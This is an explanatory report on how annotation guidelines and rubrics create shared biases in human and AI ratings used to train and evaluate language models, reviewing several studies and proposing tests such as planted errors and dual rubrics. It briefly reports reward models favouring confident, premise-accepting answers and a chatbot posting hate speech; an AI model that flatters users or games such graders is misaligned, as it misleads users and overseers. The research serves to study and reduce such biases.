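| Who or what a text refers to | "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

The students also used fewer kinds of question when they saw examples, 4 instead of 10 for the first task and 5 instead of 9 for the second. Even without examples, 38% of the questions about duration used "how long", and the examples added another 30 points.

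The percentages fit 50 questions in each cell, so "What is the name" rose from 4 questions to 16. With only ten writers, the habits of one or two people could explain part of the increase. Judging by the numbers, the same ten people also seem to have written both sets. If they saw the examples first, they may have avoided repeating themselves in the second round, which would exaggerate the difference.

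The experiment varies the instructions, as a fair test should, but it has no outside standard. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a collection of naturally occurring questions to compare with those in the experiment.

The students and crowdworkers also wrote items rather than rating outputs. Someone who has to invent a question has a reason to borrow a phrase, while a rater already has both answers on the screen. Raters who are shown a numbered list as the example of a good answer may plausibly start to favour numbered lists, particularly when they are unsure, but this study doesn't test that.

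One of its findings does carry over to rating. The training and test questions shared the same patterns because they were written from the same instructions. Across seven of the datasets, smaller models trained on all the data scored an average of 56.4 on test questions with these patterns and 52.4 on questions without them. A test full of these patterns therefore makes a model look better than it is. Similarly, if a developer uses the same guidelines to collect training labels and test ratings, a mistake in the guidelines will affect both, and the model will seem to have learned the right thing.

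### Asking for facts or for a verdict

A criterion's wording can shift everyone's labels in the same direction. The largest experiment on this is by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. Crowdworkers judged 2,000 photos or comments for each code, with 20 people judging each item in each version of the task.

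In one version, raters who had not seen the code marked which of the three features were present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a rater marked any of them. In the other, raters read the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected features as their reasons. The two versions should logically give the same result.

Raters who marked features produced more violation verdicts under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two versions gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. When the feature raters were divided on a meal, the verdicts differed significantly 63% of the time.

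Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap. Telling the feature raters what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office, did not close it. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did changing the order in which raters gave their verdict and reasons. The researchers think people give the benefit of the doubt when they accuse someone of breaking a rule, because a false accusation does harm, but not when they describe a feature such as a dog's size, which accuses nobody.

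The formula itself may cause part of the gap. Suppose a rater has an independent 10% chance of wrongly marking each of three absent features. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so the formula reports a violation for 27% of harmless items. The mistakes are random, but the formula turns them into false violations, so averaging over many raters leaves the rate at 27%.

The formula can't easily explain the whole difference, because the feature raters also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than the other group did. However, the other group selected features only as reasons for a verdict, so some of them may have stopped looking after finding one good reason.

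The same arithmetic applies when a rubric for AI outputs requires an answer to meet every part of a compound criterion, as *JHealthBench-L* does. If a criterion has three parts and a grader wrongly fails each part 10% of the time, a perfect answer passes only 73% of the time (0.9³). A rubric can therefore make every rater harsher or more lenient even when its wording is neutral.

This experiment passes the first half of the test convincingly, because raters from the same pool judged the same items under different instructions, but it has no outside standard. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct verdicts as the better labels, because automated systems are supposed to reproduce people's judgements about rules. That makes sense for a system meant to replace a human moderator, but a landlord who wants to keep out every large dog might prefer the feature labels.

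Models trained on feature labels called more items violations than people did when giving direct verdicts. This reduced the models' accuracy about as much as randomly making 20% to 40% of the labels wrong.

### Listing the criteria

A list of criteria can also change what raters think of an answer as a whole. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had two groups of crowdworkers score 900 texts from 1 to 5. Four models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. One group used whatever criteria they thought important. The other group first checked each text for a list of errors, such as false claims, repetition and irrelevance, then gave an overall score.

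Hosking and colleagues found that the second group's overall scores were more closely correlated with the errors, and concluded that the list had influenced those scores. The correlations are weak evidence for this because the people who marked the errors also gave the second set of scores. Anyone who thought they saw a mistake would tend to mark it and lower the score. The first group's scores came from different people, who may not have noticed the same mistakes, so the correlation would be higher in the second group even if the list had changed nobody's opinion.

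The average scores are more informative:

| Source of the text | Own criteria | After checking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 |
| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 |

Raters who had not seen the list ranked the human-written texts third, and those who had seen it ranked them last. Raters had marked the most factual errors in these texts, so the list may have lowered their rank by drawing attention to such errors. The two best models also swapped positions between the groups. All these differences are small, and some could be chance. But Hosking and colleagues report that raters liked the human-written texts least, which is true only of the raters who had seen the list.

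Nothing here establishes which group was right. If the developer cares about accuracy, the second group's scores may well be better.

### Tastes that the guidelines don't mention

Guidelines can also lead to shared error by leaving something out. If they don't cover a feature of an answer, raters have to judge it by their own tastes, and tastes that most of them share won't show up as disagreement. In such cases the guidelines fail to prevent a bias that the raters already had.

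Confident tone is the best-documented example. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer hesitantly or confidently. Crowdworkers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Their guidelines told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the real error rate.

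| Tone of the answers | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters generally missed most of the errors. They found the fewest in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The results were similar for answers that misrepresented something in the user's request. Complicated language had no such effect on how many factual errors raters found.

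The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 to 60 answers per tone, with 6 errors among the hesitant answers and 14 among the confident ones. The shortfall in the raters' count was about 17 points larger for confident answers than for hesitant ones, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 32 points. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers designed the experiment, so they are a less than ideal outside standard. Hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

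Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. As a check in the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower than the genuine answer over 97% of the time. But raters also marked these answers as less factual, even though the guidelines required them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad general impression evidently lowered their ratings of accuracy, and a confident tone may raise them.

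The developer would not have noticed this from an agreement figure. AC1 for factual errors in the first experiment was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. But AC1 would also have been 0.64 if each rater had flagged slightly under 16% of the answers at random.

Every rater got the same guidelines, so this experiment can't show whether different ones would have helped. It does show that naming accuracy as a criterion and telling raters to look facts up were not enough. The guidelines included no warning about tone.

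The same study found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, though it didn't separate a taste for length from differences in quality. Answers that sounded more confident also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues concede that people may also perceive good answers as more confident.

Preferences for length and formatting are at least partly visible in the labels. When Zhang and colleagues read pairs of answers that had divided raters, length and format were among the most common differences between the answers. A preference that divides raters lowers agreement, which gives the developer a reason to write a rule about it. But if nine in ten raters like bullet points, their labels will mostly agree, and the developer may never think to question that preference.

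### Clearer criteria for AI graders

Han and Kim's experiment comes closest to a full test. They asked whether clearer wording makes AI graders agree with each other, and whether it also makes them agree with people. They used three datasets with existing human ratings: news summaries from SummEval, medical conversations from HealthBench, and chatbot replies from USR.

The five graders were three Claude models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. For each dataset, Han and Kim used the original guidelines as the rubric and had a model split them into small criteria, 75 in total. The graders applied these to practice items, and the researchers counted how often each pair of graders gave different verdicts. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the criteria that caused the most disagreement. It saw the disputed items and the graders' reasons but not the human ratings.

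Almost any edit might help, so as a control, the researchers had the same editor rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from those it had not already edited. All the graders then scored new items under each version of the rubric. The table shows the differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Dataset | Agreement among graders, compared with original rubric | Agreement among graders, compared with control edits | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
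|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Agreement among graders is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The last column shows agreement with people, measured with Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro-F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR, so its values can't be compared between rows.

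On SummEval, clearer wording raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits barely changed it. But the graders did not agree more with the experts who had rated the summaries. On the other two datasets, no result met the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. The rise in alpha on USR was below their 0.05 minimum, and the apparent fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after correction for nine tests (p = 0.155).

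HealthBench was a weak test of the method. The editor rewrote only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the items. The editor also had no suitable examples to add to them.

Han and Kim offer a sensible explanation for SummEval. When a criterion has two possible meanings, an editor who hasn't seen the human ratings doesn't know which one the experts had in mind. For example, a "relevant" summary could be one that leaves out trivia or one that covers every main point. If the editor picks one meaning, the graders will agree more, but they may agree on a meaning the experts didn't intend.

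However, the main result doesn't establish this. Han and Kim compared the experts with the average score of all five graders, and averaging had already removed most of the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the rise in alpha increases the reliability of that average only from 0.87 to 0.90. If the clearer wording had removed noise and added no shared error, tau should have risen only from 0.501 to about 0.509. The confidence interval easily includes a rise of that size. Comparing each grader separately with the experts would be a more sensitive test, because a single grader's scores are noisier than the average.

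The comparison with the control edits gives a better hint of a shared error. On SummEval, the graders' tau with the experts was 0.022 lower after the edits to disputed criteria than after the control edits (95% confidence interval −0.043 to 0.000), even though the graders agreed with each other much more. If the edits had only reduced noise, tau should have been about 0.01 higher than after the control edits. The difference was in the same direction on HealthBench (−0.007) and USR (−0.012). But this was a secondary comparison with no correction for multiple tests, and all three intervals include zero.

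The experts are also an imperfect standard for this purpose, because they rated the summaries under the original guidelines. If an edit improved those guidelines, the graders' ratings could get better yet agree less with the experts' ratings.

The result can't be assumed to hold for human raters. Three of the graders and the editor are Claude models, which may read an edited sentence the same way for reasons that don't apply to five unrelated people. AI graders also reread the full rubric for every item, while people may skim it, forget it or ask a supervisor what it means. That could weaken the effect of a bad edit, although supervisors might also spread one wrong reading to everybody. The study shows that agreement can rise without a measurable gain in accuracy, but not how often that happens with people.

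The wording of a criterion can lead graders from different companies to make the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion is written in the negative, so a response meets it only if it does not ask the user for more information. While preparing the study, Han and Kim tested this criterion with an invented response that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both wrongly marked it as met, even though Haiku's own explanation correctly stated that the response should fail.

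### Guidelines with a political or cultural standard

Some guidelines shift raters in one direction on purpose. In 2025, Business Insider reported on documents that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave to the "AI tutors" who review answers from its chatbot Grok. According to CBS News, xAI used the documents to tell tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". It also told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

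xAI presents its aim as accuracy. Built In quotes Musk as wanting "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", and he has repeatedly accused other AI companies of a "woke" bias that gets in the way of the truth. From this point of view, the instructions correct a bias that is already in the model. Whether they do can't be settled by asking if tutors agree, because tutors who follow the same document will agree either way.

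Telling raters to look for one kind of bias can produce a slant even if every flag is correct. Suppose a model writes 100 answers that lean unfairly to the left and 100 that lean unfairly to the right. Raters who are told to look for left-leaning bias might flag 80 of the left-leaning answers but only 30 of the right-leaning ones. All 110 flags are correct, but 20 left-leaning and 70 right-leaning answers remain unflagged, and a model trained on these labels will learn that answers with an unfair right-leaning slant are usually acceptable.

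The press reports describe the instructions in the documents but not the labels that tutors produced, so they can't show how much the documents affected the ratings or how much the ratings affected Grok.

There is better evidence about another kind of instruction, the system prompt, which a company adds to users' requests to tell the model how to behave. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI changed Grok's instructions so that it would assume media viewpoints are biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. They concluded that the changes had systematically favoured conservative positions. According to The Decoder, Musk says Grok is committed to "political neutrality".

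The reporters were right to keep the questions the same and vary the instructions. But a system prompt acts on the model directly, not through raters, so the test doesn't show how xAI's guidelines for tutors affected Grok. The causes of Grok's public behaviour are also hard to separate. When Grok posted hate speech in 2025, PolitiFact judged that its training, its instructions on how to respond and the material it draws on had all probably contributed.

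Cultural standards get less attention because they often look like plain description. The dress code in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment depends partly on how short a skirt must be to count as "short". Raters from one place may agree closely on this but differ from raters elsewhere. The researchers recruited everyone from a single crowdworking platform, and they warn that such a group may vary less than raters in general.

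Sometimes guidelines cannot avoid favouring one culture's expectations. For the CoVal question about polygyny in Senegal, they could require answers to leave out religious commentary or to include the Islamic context. Either rule would make raters agree, but it would also train the model to take a position that many people reject.

### The case for written standards

Defenders of detailed guidelines can reply that raters share biases without them. Hosking and colleagues' first experiment supports this. Among raters who used their own criteria, the researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most and that factual errors lowered them much less. A developer who removes the guidelines because they might be biased will get labels that reflect this shared preference instead. The case for a given set of guidelines therefore depends on whether they make the shared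 error larger or smaller than it would be without them.

Guidelines can reduce a shared bias. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, examined how raters label tweets in African American English, where some words that outsiders find rude are ordinary. Raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the instructions made them aware of its dialect. This is evidence that a targeted instruction can change a judgement raters would otherwise tend to share.

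This study falls short of a fair test in the same way as Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment. The labels changed with the instructions, but there is no independent measure of which tweets are really offensive. The case that the new labels are better rests on the argument that people who don't know a dialect often misjudge it. That argument is convincing here, but the same method would work just as well with a weaker argument behind it. Instructions that make raters more lenient towards one group's speech could just as easily be written to make them harsher towards another's.

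The strongest argument for guidelines is that other people can read them. Critics could object to xAI's instructions because they were written down. If the company had instead hired tutors who shared its politics and told them to use their own judgement, the labels might have been much the same, but critics would have had no written rules to quote or dispute.

OpenAI has defended itself with a similar argument. A company spokesperson told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guidelines for ChatGPT's behaviour, includes the instruction to "assume an objective point of view". The spokesperson also said that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. OpenAI measured this itself, and the figure seems to cover real traffic of every kind. If one request in a hundred is about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political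 ones. But because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can at least test ChatGPT against it and argue about what "objective" should mean.

This benefit depends on publication. The public learned about xAI's documents for tutors from journalists. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a dataset or model disclose the exact questions that raters answered, because a small change in the question can alter the labels. Even then, readers can more easily object to what a document contains than notice what it lacks. They will argue about a rule on "woke ideology," but few would notice that a rubric for accuracy has no warning about confident tone.

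## How can a shared bias be found and reduced?

Adding raters under the same guidelines can't reveal a shared bias, because each new rater makes the same error. If a developer checks the ratings by splitting 100 raters into two groups of 50, both groups' averages will contain the error, and their close match will look reassuring.

Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA created a scheme for sorting television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting high agreement among coders. They got it, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic accidents, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. More coders using the same scheme would have repeated the mistake, but a few ordinary viewers could have pointed it out.

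Panels of AI graders may have the same weakness. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) notes that nobody has tested on real student writing whether different models' marking errors are independent. Changing the rubric can also shift all the marks together. In an experiment from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), scores rose by 7.4% of full marks when AI judges marked the same answers with less help from the rubric. If every judge's scores rise equally, the correlation between judges doesn't change.

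A useful check for shared bias needs something the raters don't already share, such as an answer key, a different standard or a different set of guidelines.

### Items with known answers

A developer can test for a shared bias by including answers whose faults it already knows among those that raters score. In their experiment on confident tone, Hosking and colleagues had to check a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. If a developer instead plants one false claim in each answer, it can compare how often raters miss the claims in confident and hesitant answers. When raters' individual errors are small, a few dozen ratings may be enough to reveal a large bias.

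Ordinary attention checks don't detect a shared bias, because a careful rater who trusts confident writing will pass them. The answer key should come from someone who didn't write the guidelines, or it may contain the same mistake.

When raters compare two answers, shared bias is easiest to find in pairs where the worse answer looks better. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs. In many, the answer people rejected was better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Earlier reward models and AI judges picked the better answer only 40% to 47% of the time.

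Guessing would be right half the time, so random error can't explain a result reliably below 50%. The judges seem to have followed misleading cues. But the researchers chose the pairs to be misleading, and used AI judges to help choose some of them, so the result doesn't show how often judges are misled in ordinary work.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer can also rewrite an answer in a more confident tone without changing its claims, then ask raters to choose between the two versions. If tone shouldn't matter, raters should choose each version about half the time.

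Suppose the confident version wins 60% of 200 such comparisons. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on these labels would give confidence a bonus of

log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

The developer can then add a warning about tone to the guidelines, give them to new raters, and see whether the bonus shrinks.

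Length is harder to test because adding 200 words to an answer always changes something else about it, so the test also needs evidence about what users wanted. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) warns that on questions of value, raters may choose an answer for its fluency or formatting rather than the view it expresses. Having raters compare answers that express opposing views in a similar style would reduce this problem.

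With AI graders, a developer can vary the rubric just as easily. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares scores under the original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order and a paraphrase. Scores tended to shift more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. This test finds graders that are sensitive to wording, but it won't find a bad criterion because an accurate paraphrase keeps the criterion intact.

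### Outcomes and independent judges

Outcomes are easiest to get for code, because tests can show whether it works. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write yes/no criteria for each programming task and an AI judge apply them to proposed fixes without running the code. They compared the scores with test results for 7,291 fixes. Within a task, a fix that passed the tests outscored one that failed about 83% of the time.

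The tests also helped expose a bias that repeating the judge's scoring would never have revealed. Among fixes that passed, those that resembled the known solution scored 0.872 on average, while those written differently scored 0.777. Gerek and colleagues conclude that some criteria described how the known solution made its change rather than what any correct change must do. Tests miss some faults, so part of the gap could be a real difference in quality.

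For career advice, the nearest equivalent is to ask users a month later whether the advice helped. This is slow, many users won't reply, and any improvement may be due to something else, such as a new manager. Asking immediately is easier, but users who have just read a confident answer may like it for the same reason the raters did.

Independent judges are often more practical. To choose between their two classifiers of controversial questions, Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people who resembled the product's users and paid each $4 for a survey of under ten minutes. They thought most of the disputed questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, so the researchers chose the classifier that flagged more questions.

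That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because participants judged whether a question called for an opinion, while the developer needed to know whether the product should block it. An outside standard has to measure what the developer cares about.

### Two rubrics, each with two panels

When there is no answer key, a developer can vary the guidelines. Two teams each write a rubric for the same task without seeing the other's work. The developer randomly divides the raters into four panels of five, gives rubric A to two panels and rubric B to the other two, and has all four score the same 200 answers. It then averages each panel's five scores for each answer.

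A panel's average score has three parts:

score = part common to both rubrics + part specific to one rubric + noise

Suppose that all the panels' scores have the same variance, which counts as 1, and that the parts are uncorrelated. Two panels with the same rubric share everything except noise. Two panels with different rubrics share only the common part. If scores correlate at 0.8 within a rubric and 0.5 across rubrics, the variance divides like this:

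| Part | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common to both rubrics | correlation across rubrics | 0.5 |
| Specific to the rubric | 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Noise | 1 − 0.8 | 0.2 |

A developer with only rubric A would see the 0.8 and probably be satisfied. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the 0.3 gap is very roughly ±0.12, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 answers, the margin is about ±0.23.

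Larger panels would make the agreement look even better. Using fifteen raters per panel instead of five would reduce the noise from 0.2 to about 0.07. The correlation within a rubric would rise to 0.92, but the rubric-specific part would grow from 30% to 35% of the total variance.

Some of the rubric-specific part may reflect real quality rather than error, for example if only one team included safety in its rubric. The developer should read the answers on which the A and B panels differ most and find the criteria responsible. It should also compare average scores, because correlations don't show whether one rubric produces lower scores throughout.

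This design can't detect an error common to both rubrics. The common 0.5 could be entirely quality, or 0.3 quality and 0.2 a shared liking for confident answers. Either way, the correlations would be 0.8 and 0.5. The risk is greatest when the two teams have similar backgrounds or all the raters come from one crowdworking site. The developer can recruit raters from a second source, but people from each source should use both rubrics. Otherwise the developer can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the people.

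Using two rubrics can also improve the labels themselves. Suppose the common part is all quality and the developer can afford ten ratings per answer. If all ten raters use one rubric, the squared correlation between the average score and quality is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.56

If five use each rubric, averaging halves the rubric-specific part as well as the noise:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.67

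The full experiment needs 4,000 ratings, or about 333 hours of work at five minutes each. Raters for the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries, earned $28 to $90 an hour, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). At those rates, raters' pay would total about $9,000 to $30,000. Writing the second rubric may take little extra work. For RubricBench, two people drafted each rubric independently, and a reviewer kept only the criteria on which they agreed. A developer that already works this way could test the two drafts before merging them.

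The closest measurement again comes from Gerek and colleagues, who had an AI agent write three separate rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks. When the judge scored the same fixes repeatedly with one rubric, its scores correlated at 0.985. Scores under different rubrics correlated at about 0.87, though on a larger set of fixes. On a common set of 400 fixes, scores varied about four times as much between rubrics (standard deviation 0.081) as between repeated judgements with the same rubric (0.020).

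The choice of rubric mattered much less for overall accuracy. Fixes that passed the tests outscored those that failed about 84%, 84% and 82% of the time under the three sets of rubrics. But on a given task, any two rubrics put four fixes in the same order only about a third of the time. A developer could safely use any of these sets to compare systems over many tasks, but should hesitate to reject a piece of work because of one rubric.

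The same model wrote all three sets from the same prompt, so they may share its blind spots. Human raters would also be much less consistent than this judge when repeating their work. The study shows that the design is workable, but it doesn't show how large the rubric-specific part is for human raters.

### Finding the bias after training

A developer may have a reward model but no record of what its raters valued. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that turns such a model into a readable rubric. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to choose between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours rubrics that lead to choices matching the reward model's.

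They applied this to two reward models, one trained on feedback from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on feedback from experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for ordinary users put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and favoured answers that accepted the user's premise in a confident tone. The experts' rubric favoured direct answers and penalised invented details. A third reward model, trained on people's opinions of how web pages looked, scored an attractive page with broken buttons higher than a plainer one.

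The groups had judged different prompts and answers, so some of the contrast may come from the material. The comparison would be much cleaner if both groups judged the same pairs. The readable rubrics are also approximate. Those for ordinary users matched about 76% of preferences on new pairs. Sodhi and colleagues don't yet know whether editing a rubric and training on the edited version would reliably remove a bias.

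### Changing how raters work

If raters copy the examples in their instructions, the developer can vary those examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of examples, showing each person a different random sample, and watching for repeated patterns during the work. They didn't test this remedy. Adding more examples isn't enough, because workers exaggerated the pattern even in some datasets that had used relatively many. Someone also has to check every new example, and a pool drawn from raters' own work could reproduce their habits.

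The rating form can include a "rubric does not fit" option with space for a reason. A rater could then report that an answer is condescending when the rubric has no criterion for tone. Reading the reasons takes time, and many will be useless. When OpenAI collected criteria from the public, it had to remove entries such as "+1" and "I like this". Raters can also report only the problems they notice. A rater who believes a false claim because it sounds confident won't report that the tone misled them.

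Recording which guideline clause decided each label gives more precise information. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Let Guidelines Guide You* with 200 sentences from the news. Two raters used 12 guidelines to label each sentence subjective or objective. Another two chose only the guidelines that applied, and the researchers converted these choices into labels.

The pair who chose guidelines often disagreed about which to choose, with an alpha of 0.29 on the first hundred sentences and 0.39 on the second. In 66 of their 115 disagreements, both choices led to the same label, so comparing only the labels would have counted these cases as agreement. The other pair said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and otherwise relied on their own criteria. Two raters per method are too few to generalise from, but the study shows that raters can give the same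 label while interpreting the rules differently.

Recording which guideline clause raters cite for each label helps to trace a shared error. If raters mislabel 20 items whose correct labels are known, and cite clause 7 for 15 of them, the developer knows which clause to examine. If the developer rewrites that clause, it can start by relabelling the items for which raters cited it. Ruggeri and colleagues advise against asking for the label and the clause together, because raters may choose the label first and then look for a clause to justify it.

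This method took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. A developer could use it on a random tenth of the items, which would add about 15% to the total time.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

A majority vote records a 3–2 split and a 5–0 result as the same label. *CALMA* (2025) cites earlier work in favour of keeping each person's label to preserve differences between social and cultural groups. If the raters later turn out to be mostly from one country, a developer that kept individual labels can give more weight to the other raters, which it couldn't do with only the majority votes. Storing the labels costs almost nothing, although the developer has to protect raters' privacy if it also keeps details about them.

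Individual labels also make it possible to train a model that predicts the spread of opinion. Instead of predicting that answer A will win, the model might predict that 60% of people will choose A and 40% will choose B. Training can minimise the cross-entropy,

−Σ q_k log p_k

where q_k is the share of raters who chose label k and p_k is the share that the model predicted. If the true split is 60–40, a model that predicts 60–40 scores 0.67, and one that predicts 95–5 scores 1.23, which is worse. By majority vote, both models are right. Kraus and Kroll recommend measures of this kind when disagreement is part of what the labels should capture. They also suggest checking whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items where people actually disagree.

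Estimating the spread of ratings well takes many raters. If the true share is 60%, an estimate from five raters has a standard error of 22 percentage points, and an estimate from 50 still has one of 7. The method also doesn't find errors that all raters make. If they all like confident answers, the model will accurately predict near-unanimous ratings without identifying the shared bias.

### Publishing guidelines and asking the public

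Publishing guidelines lets outsiders challenge them, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives this as a reason for publishing OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced an edition in the public domain, which anyone may adapt. Ruggeri and colleagues want all labelled data to come with its guidelines. A developer might reasonably withhold parts of a safety policy that would help people evade it, but this doesn't justify withholding the rest.

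OpenAI has also asked the public to judge the behaviour these guidelines call for. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) draws on the same survey as CoVal, the company's set of rubrics written partly by the public. Participants each ranked answers to 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

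OpenAI used two methods to turn these gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested which edits would bring its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read people's explanations and drafted the changes. The automatic method was faster, but in one conversation it missed that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected others.

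The 80% figure is hard to interpret. The ranking model's training included data on human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that data rather than from the Spec. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't correct a misreading of their views.

The CoVal rubrics cover 986 prompts, with about 15,000 criteria after cleaning. In a follow-up test of 140 of the prompts, Hitzig and colleagues found that the rubric scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd's combined ranking, while individual raters' choices matched that ranking on a little over 60%. Results were similar for people who had written criteria and people who had not, so the rubrics don't merely reflect the tastes of the people who wrote them.

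For each follow-up prompt, though, a model had rewritten one of the three answers to satisfy criteria from the rubric. On the original answers, the full rubrics matched the crowd on only 61% of pairs. OpenAI says the two figures aren't directly comparable because the sets of answers were so different. In a stronger test, OpenAI's staff would write rubrics for the same prompts, and separate panels would use the two versions.

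### Objections to several standards

Using two rubrics can be useful for testing even if the developer then adopts only one. Training on labels from both may make the model inconsistent. If one rubric rewards a warning about legal risks and the other penalises it, for example, the model may give the warning unpredictably. This is a good reason not to mix conflicting labels without recording their source.

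Outside panels also have biases. OpenAI's 2025 participants had to read English, and Sodhi and colleagues' results suggest that a panel of ordinary users would have rewarded confident answers more than the company's experts did. Public input can therefore introduce the error the developer wants to remove. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different problem with Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project that drew principles for a model from public votes. The model would follow the principles most participants chose even when it answered people who had rejected them. Developers have good reason to treat an outside panel as one source of evidence, and to trust it more on what users want than on whether a claim is true.

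Some tasks need one rule. If a model must refuse to help with weapons, a user shouldn't get a different answer because the raters for that prompt had a more permissive rubric. In these cases, the developer should look for alternative standards while writing the rule, then have all raters apply the final version.

### Matching the method to the task

Kraus and Kroll sort labelling tasks by how much they depend on the person doing them. At one end are tasks such as counting words, where disagreement means somebody made a mistake. In the middle are tasks that guidelines can define well but that still have unclear cases. At the other end are tasks that draw on people's own experiences and beliefs. A developer can begin similarly by asking what would show that a label was wrong.

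A task is about factual accuracy if a source, test or calculation could show whether the answer is correct. For these tasks, the developer should use one rubric, plant known errors, and vary the tone of the answers that contain them. When raters disagree, someone should check the claim rather than accept the majority view, since one rater may have found evidence that four others missed.

**When raters apply a safety policy, only the written rule can show a shared bias.** This task calls for prescriptive labelling, and a sample of raters should record the clause behind each decision. Comparing raters' labels with those of the people who wrote the policy can show whether raters understand it. OpenAI does something similar for AI graders. A post on its alignment blog describes adding a short, human-checked rubric to each test prompt, partly to find out where models already interpret the Model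 Spec as intended without one. These checks don't show whether the policy is right, so independent experts and the people it affects should review it too.

If only people's own preferences could reveal a shared bias, the task is about taste or value. The developer should then use descriptive labelling by people who resemble the users, and keep every label. If the developer needs a rubric for training, it should compare at least two on a sample before choosing one. When users want different things, the developer can let them choose a style. If it needs a single default, it should say whose views that default follows.

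Many answers need all three treatments. In the career example, someone can look up whether a qualification exists, and the developer can set a policy on whether the model may recommend quitting a job without savings. To find out whether five short ideas are better than five long ones, the developer has to ask people who wanted help with their careers.
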